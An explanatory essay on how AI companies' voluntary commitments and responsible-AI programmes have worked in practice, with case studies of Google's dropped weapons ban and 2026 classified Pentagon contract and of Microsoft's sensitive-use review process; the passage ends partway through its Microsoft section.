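# Trust, accountability and the responsible-AI movement in industry: what voluntary commitments have and have not delivered

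## What a voluntary commitment is, and how to tell whether it was kept

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct when no law requires it to. Since about 2016, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have made many such promises, publishing ethical principles, ruling out certain uses of their technology and signing safety pledges with governments. These promises are part of a wider movement for responsible AI, meaning AI that is built and used fairly, safely and openly, and many companies run programmes under the same name. They are a form of self-regulation, in which an industry or a single company sets and enforces its own rules.

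Few of the promises carried a penalty for breaking them. They may still have mattered, since companies have reputations to protect and employees who remember what their employer said. But they are hard to assess, because a company can keep a promise without changing what it does, or break one without outsiders finding out.

### From lists of principles to pledges with governments

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) identified 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each,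 and privacy in 47.

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and there was less agreement on the details of the principles than on their names. Documents that called for transparency differed on what a developer should disclose: the source code, the data, the system's limitations, or just the fact that AI was in use. They also differed on how to achieve it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions were suggested mostly by private companies. The number of documents kept growing, and by April 2020 the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch had collected more than 160. Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of them.

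From 2023 governments began to ask for promises directly. In July of that year the Biden administration announced commitments by seven US companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. One is red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Another is the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because whoever copies them has the model. The companies also promised public reports on what each significant new model could and could not do. They intended all this to hold until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Two later rounds of signing brought the total to 16 companies, according to Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

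The British and South Korean governments announced another set of commitments in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The 16 original signatories included Samsung, the French firm Mistral AI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, and the UK government had added more names by February 2025. The text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Each signatory promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and technology executives agreed to the newest pledge, a set of voluntary standards that include independent audits, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

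These promises differ a good deal in how easily an outsider could recognise a breach.

| Kind of promise | Example | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | AI should be fair, a value in 68 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected | Hard to say, because people mean different things by fairness |
| Ban on a use | Google's 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons | Work on a weapon, once somebody has settled what counts as one |
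| Resource pledge | OpenAI's 2023 promise of a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, for research on controlling AI more capable than people | A smaller share, which only the company's own records would show |
| If-then safety policy | The Seoul signatories' promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds | Release of a model above a threshold that the company itself sets and measures |
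| Pledge signed with a government | The 2023 White House promise of internal and external red-teaming | Release of a major new model without such tests |

The kinds overlap. The Seoul text, for instance, is both an if-then policy and a pledge to governments.

### What accountability requires

A written commitment is not enough to hold a company accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition is strict enough to try on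 companies.

Bovens allows for informal consequences, such as having to give an account in front of television cameras. Consequences can also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves parliament to act. But he insists that some sanction be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

Suppose a company posts on its website the principle that its AI will treat people fairly, then sells a model that a bank uses to screen loan applicants. The posting identifies an actor, the first of Bovens's elements, but supplies none of the others. The company owes a rejected applicant no explanation, and the principle describes only an intention, while Bovens requires an actor to explain what it did. The applicant can ask questions, but the company doesn't have to answer. No one is responsible for judging whether the model was fair, or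 even for deciding which meaning of fairness applies. If the model did discriminate, the bank may face legal consequences, but the principle itself provides for none. Publishing the model's test results would help, but Bovens regards transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

The word "accountable" can hide the same gap. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are to be accountable for developing their models safely. In AGORA's copy of the text, the means are "internal accountability and governance frameworks" with staff and resources to match, which makes each company its own forum. The signatories also promise to publish information on how they carry out the commitments, and to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments, so an outside forum would have some information to work from. *Two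 Concepts of Accountability*, a later paper by Bovens, separates accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. The Seoul passage on accountability is mostly about the virtue.

Publishing a promise can still open a company to scrutiny from people it did not choose. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* calls a public vow "not meaningless" because employees, advocacy groups and academics can try to hold the company to it. AlgorithmWatch puts the burden of proof on the company, and considers it fair to assume window-dressing where there is no governance mechanism at all. Critics use the term "ethics washing" when companies talk about ethics to look responsible or ward off regulation without changing their conduct.

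### Why principles have done more in medicine

The AI principles of the 2010s closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. This resemblance lent them credibility because medicine has had some success with its principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the comparison is misleading because AI development lacks four things that the medical principles rely on.

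Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders. The American Medical Association wrote its first code of ethics in 1847, and the profession has revised its standards since, often after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of what a good practitioner does.

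Medicine also has ethics committees, licensing boards and decided cases to help turn principles into practical rules. The equivalent methods in AI came mostly from universities, and Mittelstadt expected firms to drop them when they required time or money. Medicine also has sanctions. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. In most countries, a software engineer expelled from a professional association can continue working in the field.

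Evidence on codes of conduct in other fields partly supports Mittelstadt. He cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies, in which codes discernibly reduced unethical behaviour at work only where organisations had built them into their culture and actively enforced them. He also cites an experiment in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, made little difference to the decisions of software engineers and students. Thilo Hagendorff, who analysed 22 of the major AI guidelines, asked whether such documents affect decisions in the field and answered "No, most often not." In Mittelstadt's view, a developer gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations and can improve its reputation straight away.

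Defenders of principles reply that a principle can change how members of a profession think, as well as what they are instructed to do. Doctors once assumed that they knew best. Respect for patients' autonomy displaced that assumption and now shapes how doctors apply the rule of informed consent. A doctor who believes in the principle makes sure the patient has understood, where another might settle for a signature. Engineers who have learned to think mainly about efficiency and scale might change similarly.

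That seems right but incomplete. The meta-analysis also found that culture matters, but it found culture working together with enforcement. The reply therefore supports having principles alongside binding rules better than it supports relying on principles alone, and Mittelstadt could accept most of it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The 2023 commitments put companies under a duty to "earn the people's trust", in the White House's words. Philosophers distinguish trust, an attitude that one party has towards another, from trustworthiness, a property of the party being trusted, and either can exist without the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust*, Carolyn McLeod calls trust justified when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy. A person can therefore be justified in trusting a company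 that later turns out to be untrustworthy.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill considers "more trust" a poor aim because trust can be misplaced, as it was by the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff. *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* (2013) argues that people need to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to others, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the particular matter at hand. An AI company might be excellent at testing its models but unreliable about waiting for the results when a rival is about to release. O'Neill's example of good evidence is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. This policy makes the shop vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a reason to believe what it says. By that standard, a company's promise is better evidence if the company stands to lose something by breaking it.

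According to McLeod, trust involves accepting some risk, and past a certain point, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person. An external audit, in which an outside body checks whether a company's controls exist and work, may give the public good grounds to rely on the company without settling whether they would trust it unmonitored.

### Five questions to ask of a commitment

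1. What exactly did the company promise?
2. Did it keep the promise?
3. What was the counterfactual effect, that is, the difference the promise made compared with what the company would have done without it?
4. Who outside the company could check?
5. What followed if the company broke the promise?

The first thing to check is the wording, because whether a company kept a commitment can depend on it. Where the 2023 White House text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a weaker model without red-teaming it and still keep the commitment. Some of the commitments are specific enough to score, such as the promise of a report for every significant new model within scope. Others are too vague, such as the one in which companies "commit generally" to protecting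 children, among other things. All 16 signatories accepted essentially the same list although their businesses differed, so some items, as Wang and colleagues observe, made little sense for some of them. A commitment may also allow for changes. The Seoul signatories said that their approaches might evolve and that they would explain any changes publicly, so a company that openly loosens its policy has not necessarily broken its word.

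It is harder to tell whether a voluntary commitment changed what companies did than whether they kept it. In 1995 German industry associations promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 they had met most of their targets. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, who edited a book of case studies on voluntary environmental programmes, write in the magazine *Resources* that researchers looked at the effect on cement makers, the only industry with long enough records. Annual gains in fuel efficiency under the promise were about the same as the average over the previous two decades, so the promise seems to have changed very little in that industry.

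Another method is to compare participants with similar firms that stayed out. Researchers did this for Climate Wise, a 1990s US programme on greenhouse gases, and found little or no effect on fuel use. Across the energy and climate programmes in the book, the effects were below 10% and typically about 5%, which the editors do not consider trivial. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) concludes that the environmental effectiveness of such approaches is "often questionable".

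Both comparisons are hard to make for AI. Many of the leading developers signed, so there are few similar firms to compare them with, and their record of safety practice before signing is short. Better evidence often comes from whether a company adopted a practice before or after promising it, and whether it continued the practice once the promise had lapsed.

Wang and colleagues found that, except for the one on public reporting, the White House commitments gave the public no way to verify what companies had done, even though one stated goal of the commitments was to increase public trust. The researchers recommend regular public disclosure. But more checking is not always better. O'Neill recalls a midwife who complained that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. An AI audit could likewise take up a safety team's time while confirming little more than that the right forms exist.

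Penalties have been scarcer still. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the White House commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The 2026 accord does provide for audits, but it is voluntary and only "morally binding" (*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, Free Press Journal, 2026). Danish firms that signed voluntary energy agreements in the 1990s received a tax rebate, which they had to repay in full if they did not follow through. Companies that sign AI pledges have no such rebate to lose, so any consequences for breaking them have to come from elsewhere, such as employees or customers who leave, or a regulator with powers over misleading claims.

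## Google's AI Principles, from the 2018 weapons ban to the 2026 Pentagon contract

Google's ban on AI for weapons began as a concession to its own staff. In 2018 the company was working for the US Department of Defense on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones to help choose targets. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, but roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that employees petitioned in April and dozens resigned in May, though TechSpot reports only that "at least 13" resigned. Google announced in early June that it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles for AI.

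Most of the seven were broad aims of the kind found in other companies' documents, such as benefiting society and avoiding unfair bias. The post also had a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", in which Google promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

- "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm"
- weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
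- AI that would "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms"
- any technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

The item on overall harm let Google proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three items had no such exception, but their wording left a good deal to interpretation. Injury is plainly the principal purpose of a missile's guidance system, but a general-purpose model that helps an officer pick targets is covered only if that use counts as its "implementation". Pichai also made clear that Google was ruling out only particular uses and would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

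Pichai called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that he did not specify how Google would be held accountable for following them. An outside advisory council that Google announced in 2019 lasted little more than a week, which left Google to interpret its own ban. Google had also kept the right to change the ban. Pichai's post mentioned a willingness to adapt, and a later official version, Google's *AI Principles*, ended the list by saying that "this list may evolve".

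### What the ban did while it lasted

In October 2018, within months of adopting the ban, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned in 2026 from Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, credits the principles for this in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). At the time, Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The ban may therefore have been only part of the reason for the withdrawal.

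Project Maven continued without Google's AI, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over the work. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, who runs Google's global affairs, wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over some of the workloads and run them on ordinary Google Cloud servers. Walker described the handover as consistent with the principles. On a literal reading it was, because Google had promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons and was now only renting out computers. Employees who had signed the petition to keep Google out of drone warfare might have disagreed.

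Google kept seeking military business that the ban allowed. In November 2019, Walker ruled out working directly on weapons but said Google had Pentagon contracts for cybersecurity, business automation and deepfake detection, and wanted more. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019) quotes him as saying "It's been frustrating" about the impression that Google opposed national security work. *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts—again* (Carpenter, 2021) reports that in 2021 the company sought a place in the successor to the cloud contract it had walked away from. In December 2022, it won a share of that $9 billion programme.

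The hardest case for the ban was Project Nimbus, a contract Google signed in 2021. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes it as supplying Israel's military and leading weapons makers with advanced AI tools. Google has maintained that the contract is not aimed at weapons work. A ban defined by a technology's purpose allows a company to sell general-purpose tools to an arms manufacturer, and outsiders have little means of finding out how the manufacturer uses them.

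The ban kept Google's own AI out of one targeting programme and probably helped keep the company out of one large bid. It did not stop Maven, and it held back Google's wider defence business for about four years at most. Its effect on weapons projects that Google never sought is harder to judge, because companies seldom announce contracts they decided not to pursue.

### The list disappears

On 4 February 2025 Google announced revised principles that omit the earlier list of prohibited uses and no longer mention weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. The new text replaces the seven objectives with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development, and collaboration. Google commits to developing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It also promises human oversight and due diligence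 in line with international law and human rights.

In 2018 Google had already promised to go ahead only where benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", but it also ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance whatever the expected benefit. Since 2025 it has been free to weigh the benefits and risks of these uses like any others. Google also used to rule out technologies that conflicted with human rights, but now treats human rights as a standard for its oversight to follow.

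Google's stated reason was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Hassabis argued the company needed to work with governments so democratic values would prevail. This argument has some merit. OpenAI and Meta had loosened their own restrictions on military use in 2024, and Maven had shown that when one company refuses a job, another may take it. Turner replies that working with democracies does not require a company to accept every use they ask for. Google could supply missile defence, for example, and still refuse to let AI select targets without human control.

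Google did not break the 2018 promise as worded, because it had warned that the list might change and then changed it publicly. Some employees had reason to expect a more lasting commitment. According to Turner, DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 on the explicit promise that its AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. No one had a way to hold Google to the list once it decided to drop it.

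### The classified contract

Google's work for the Pentagon then grew quickly. In December 2025 it agreed to supply Gemini, its main family of AI models, to all three million Pentagon personnel for unclassified work. The Alphabet Workers Union's board was "deeply troubled" by the deal, according to the *AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025). Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use on classified networks as well, and blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused.

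On Monday 27 April, Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Reported signature counts range from 560 to more than 600. The signatories included over 20 directors and vice presidents, and about a third asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation. "We feel that our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility," they wrote, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). Google signed the contract at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

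The news came out the next day. The Information reported that the deal permits the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" (cited in Reuters, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026). Google told Bloomberg that it had amended an existing contract to provide access through an API, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Google's models.

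Neither party has published the contract, so outsiders know it only through unnamed sources and a few phrases in the press. One clause, covering the two uses that worried staff most, states that the AI is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers consider the clause weak because "should not", unlike "shall not", creates no duty, and the reported text does not define appropriate oversight. Experts cited by Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, concluded that the clause places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

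Requiring that a use be lawful may add little protection against surveillance. The same experts say current US law allows the government to buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system, which would amount to mass surveillance.

The contract also gives Google no right to veto how the government uses its technology, and it requires the company to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, interprets the requirement as a duty to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use the government wants.

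Suppose an intelligence analyst asks Gemini to identify likely protesters from location records that an agency has bought. On Google's ordinary service, a filter might block the request, or Google's staff might notice the pattern and suspend the account. On a classified network, the Pentagon could ask Google to relax the filter, and Google's staff would not see the request or the answer because the network is not connected to the public internet. Even if they found out some other way, Google would have no right to veto a lawful use. This is why the employees asked Google in their letter to reject all classified work instead of negotiating better wording.

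A provider normally sees the requests that pass through its API. Turner suspects that in this case Google supplies servers that run inside the military's own secure data centres, where the company would not see those requests. In a letter of 6 July to Pichai and the heads of other suppliers, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that it was impossible to assess any safeguards without the full contract. She requested a copy and asked what the companies' security-cleared staff can see and whether a company can end a use that crosses one of its red lines.

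The contract might not have broken the 2018 ban. Gemini is not a weapon, and its principal purpose is not to injure anyone. But if the Pentagon used it to select targets, Google would have had to decide whether that counted as an "implementation" that directly facilitates injury, and it could only do so if it knew about the use. Employees asking about such uses could at least have quoted the 2018 ban, but by April 2026 the company's principles no longer included it.

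### Google's case

Google stood by the deal. Walker, by now its president of global affairs, defended military work in a memo to staff on the Tuesday, without confirming that the contract existed. "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote, as quoted in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). He also endorsed what he called a consensus that current AI is unsuitable for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. More broadly, he argued that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to the Financial Times, as relayed in *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026).

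OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. A Google spokesperson said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud firms supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The other firms' agreements make Google's decision easier to understand, but they do not answer the objection that nobody at Google can check whether the limits hold. Some contracts were also more permissive than others. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, judged Google's "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

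The best evidence in Google's favour is its withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google had advanced in the contest when it told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was withdrawing. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed attribute the decision to an internal ethics review. Google had dropped its weapons ban a year earlier, which suggests that the review process still applied part of the ban. Turner, one of the company's harshest critics, accepts that the review has real force "at least sometimes, on some projects".

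But a reviewer can recognise a drone swarm from the project description. A contract for any lawful purpose does not describe each use, so Google has no description to review and cannot weigh the benefits of an operation it will never hear about. The drone decision is also a poor guide to what Google would refuse next, because the company did not publicly give ethics as the reason.

Hassabis told staff that nothing had changed about the principles. Both versions include the test of benefits against risks, but the earlier one also listed things Google would not do whatever the benefits, and Hassabis had helped to announce the removal of that list. Turner pointed out the discrepancy in an internal discussion channel on his last day, and he reports that many colleagues said they were disappointed.

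Hassabis and Turner disagree about how to control a powerful company. According to Turner, Hassabis doubts that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch" and puts more faith in having trustworthy people take part in decisions. Turner answers that an executive faces the same crunch with less transparency and more to lose, since shares and friendships tie executives to the company. He concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. But the reported terms contain no binding limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it is hard to see what that presence achieved in this negotiation.

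### The people who resigned

Turner had spent about two months trying to prevent the deal. He organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which drew some 250 signatures. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits on government contracts and a seven-seat review body that could delay a deal by up to ten days. Google's leaders could overrule the body, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would have to disclose it. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, whose assessment Turner never received. Turner admits that the Pentagon would have rejected such terms, and he wanted Google to refuse the deal if it did.

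When Google signed, he left without taking a job at a rival. In June, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also resigned. Mayrhofer wrote to colleagues that management had "lost its moral compass", and objected to the company's military ties and its retreat from environmental commitments, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026).

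Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently, stopped working the day after the contract became public. She used sick leave and holiday, and left in October. She told Biddle that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people, citing the Israeli contract as well as the American one. In her farewell letter, she went further than the petitioners, writing that she no longer believed the technology would do more good than harm.

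Dean left in August to found a company. Turner welcomed his departure as honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees have publicly said they resigned over the deal, but Google was also losing senior researchers to competitors at the time, so a departure alone is not evidence of protest.

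Other staff organised from inside the company. In May, Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that DeepMind employees in the UK were trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. Their demands included the return of the ban on weapons and surveillance tools, an independent ethics body, and a right for researchers to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google could find a union agreement harder to withdraw than the principles on its website.

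### Why staff pressure worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

The protest in 2026 was smaller. About 600 people signed the letter before the deal, and perhaps a thousand had signed by early May, compared with about 4,000 in 2018. Many employees did not know there was a letter to sign. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that Google had never clearly told staff that it was negotiating the contract or, later, that it had signed it. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that after 2018 the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

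In 2018, Google's employees served as what Bovens calls an accountability forum. They found out what the company was doing, demanded an explanation and could punish it by leaving. By 2026, they knew less and their threat to leave was less effective. Layoffs had weakened their position, and Laura Nolan thinks that managers now hope AI will replace some engineers. Turner judged that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, so he focused his campaign on one person whom the company could hardly replace.

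Refusing the Pentagon's terms, as staff were asking, had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it could let the small Maven contract expire, with little pressure from its rivals' choices. By 2026 the US defence budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, The Next Web reported, and most of Google's main competitors had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon had given its AI contractors until July to accept them, and Anthropic's treatment showed what might happen to a company that refused. These pressures probably mattered more than the size of the petition, because even 4,000 staff would have been asking Google to risk a confrontation with the government that Maven never involved.

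The product also differed. Maven was a specific project to analyse drone footage, so employees could see what they were objecting to. Pentagon staff already used Gemini for everyday work, so the new contract could pass for an extension of an existing service. A promise about "weapons" fits a project like Maven much better than a tool for everyday work.

Staff did have some influence in 2026, but on the Pentagon rather than on Google. In March the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner reproduces, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the protests. Their doubts grew when Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, because the officials feared Google might back out again. Google signed the Pentagon contract about six weeks later. Scott Kupor, a Trump administration official, publicly welcomed Walker's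 memo as a "very different response" from the one in 2018.

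## Responsible-AI teams and ethics boards inside companies

Google withdrew from the drone contest as a result of an internal ethics review, which is one way companies try to apply their principles. Some companies have a central office that writes rules and examines risky projects. Others place ethics specialists in product teams, employ researchers to study the harms of AI, or ask outsiders for advice. Most of these people depend on the company for their pay and information, and they can question its conduct only as far as its executives allow.

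### How Microsoft reviews a risky project

Microsoft has described its own programme. In 2017 it set up Aether, an advisory committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts, and in 2018 it adopted six principles: fairness, inclusiveness, transparency, accountability, reliability and safety, and privacy and security. The Office of Responsible AI followed in 2019 to coordinate the programme and review the riskiest projects. According to Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper from May 2023, the programme answers to a council chaired by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and above that council to a board committee. Engineering and sales teams also have "Responsible AI Champions", who look out for problems and advise their colleagues.

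Employees must report a project as a "sensitive use" if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Reviewers from the office read the team's documents, question its members and consult specialists. They then set conditions for the project, in addition to the rules that apply to every AI product.

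Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training unit for other organisations, follows one case through an early form of this process. A law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An Aether working group considered each purpose separately and rejected the use at traffic stops as premature, because the technology made mistakes that could lead to wrongful arrests, and made them more often with women and minorities. It allowed a trial inside the prisons, provided that people kept control of the system, that the agency trained its staff, and that it came back to Microsoft before extending the use. Microsoft's senior leaders decide novel, high-impact cases with advice from Aether.

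The office had handled just over 600 sensitive-use cases by May 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) puts the total at more than 1,900 by June 2026, with over 450 in the last twelve months. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous tools, and nearly 30% were systems built for a particular customer. Microsoft has given examples of projects it refused, such as a California police department's plan to run facial recognition on body cameras. But these totals do not separate refusals from approvals, so outsiders cannot tell from them how often a review stops a project.

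### What a product team has to do

The rules for ordinary products are in the Responsible AI Standard, whose second version Microsoft (2022) released publicly that June. A team that follows it works through steps like these:

1. Before development starts, it writes an assessment of how the system could affect people and society, and gets the approval of designated reviewers. It updates the assessment at least once a year and whenever it adds a new use.
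2. It compares the system with Microsoft's lists of restricted and sensitive uses, and reports any match.
3. It sets out how the system will solve the problem it is for, chooses measures of success, and tests the system against them.
4. It names the people who will oversee the system and tests whether they can understand it, override it and resist relying on it too much.
5. It identifies groups of people whom the system might serve worse, sets a largest acceptable gap in performance between groups, and measures the gap.
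6. It publishes the system's capabilities and limits, including any gap between groups that remains.

The fifth step grew out of a March 2020 report by academics that speech-to-text products from across the industry made nearly twice as many errors with some Black speakers as with white speakers. Microsoft concluded that its pre-release tests had not covered enough of the ways people speak.

Suppose a team now finds that its product gets 10% of words wrong for one group and 19% for another, after setting a maximum gap of three percentage points. It must reconsider its training data and design. If a gap remains, it must document any "justifiable factors" behind it, such as background noise, and tell customers. The fairness requirement does not forbid the team from releasing the product with that gap. Similarly, under the human oversight rule, a team that misses its own criteria must agree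 with its reviewers on a plan to manage the shortfall until it can close it.

Microsoft therefore tells its teams what to measure but largely lets them choose the pass mark. This is still much more than a principle of fairness provides, because the team has to write down a target before it knows the result, and a reviewer can ask why if the team misses it.

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, adding a chapter on how it uses other companies' AI and extra requirements for specific cases such as agents. In September 2026 it also published a draft code of conduct for its own models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability and task completion. A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in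 training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody could yet check whether a model trained on it followed it.

### What the programme changed

The Standard led Microsoft to remove some features that customers could already use. When it published the document, Microsoft (2022) announced that it was retiring the parts of its Azure Face service meant to infer people's emotions from their faces. Experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, and that a link between expression and feeling may not hold across regions and groups. Microsoft also retired features that guessed a person's age or gender, and limited facial recognition to approved customers and uses, with a transition period for existing customers.

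Microsoft tied its decision to drop emotion recognition to a specific requirement in the Standard, that a system must be a valid solution to the problem it is sold for, and it gave up a product to meet that requirement. It might have dropped the technology anyway, because critics had attacked it for years. Microsoft ended open access to the technology and promised to look carefully at other systems that infer emotions, but it did not promise never to build one.

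More often, a review changes a product. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a tool that drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. After a sensitive-use review, the tool stays off until the radiologist asks for it, and no draft can enter a patient's record without the radiologist's approval. Another review dealt with the risk that the voice feature of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, might imitate real people. The product team added a check that blocks any output that differs too much from the voices on offer.

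Outsiders have tested a few of these products. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) reports that NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, asked the company's Designer image generator for pictures supporting well-known political falsehoods. Of the 275 images it produced, 12% were problematic. Microsoft strengthened the filters, re-entered the prompts that had caused problems, and found that 3.6% of the resulting images were problematic. NewsGuard's test is better evidence than the retest, because Microsoft ran the retest itself.

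Microsoft publishes these reports because it voluntarily committed in 2023 to release one every year. The third appeared around the beginning of September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*). Microsoft has kept its promise so far, though it also decides what goes into the reports.

### The team that Microsoft cut

In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and around seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs*. Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (2023) reports that the remaining members learned on a Zoom call on 6 March that they were being laid off.

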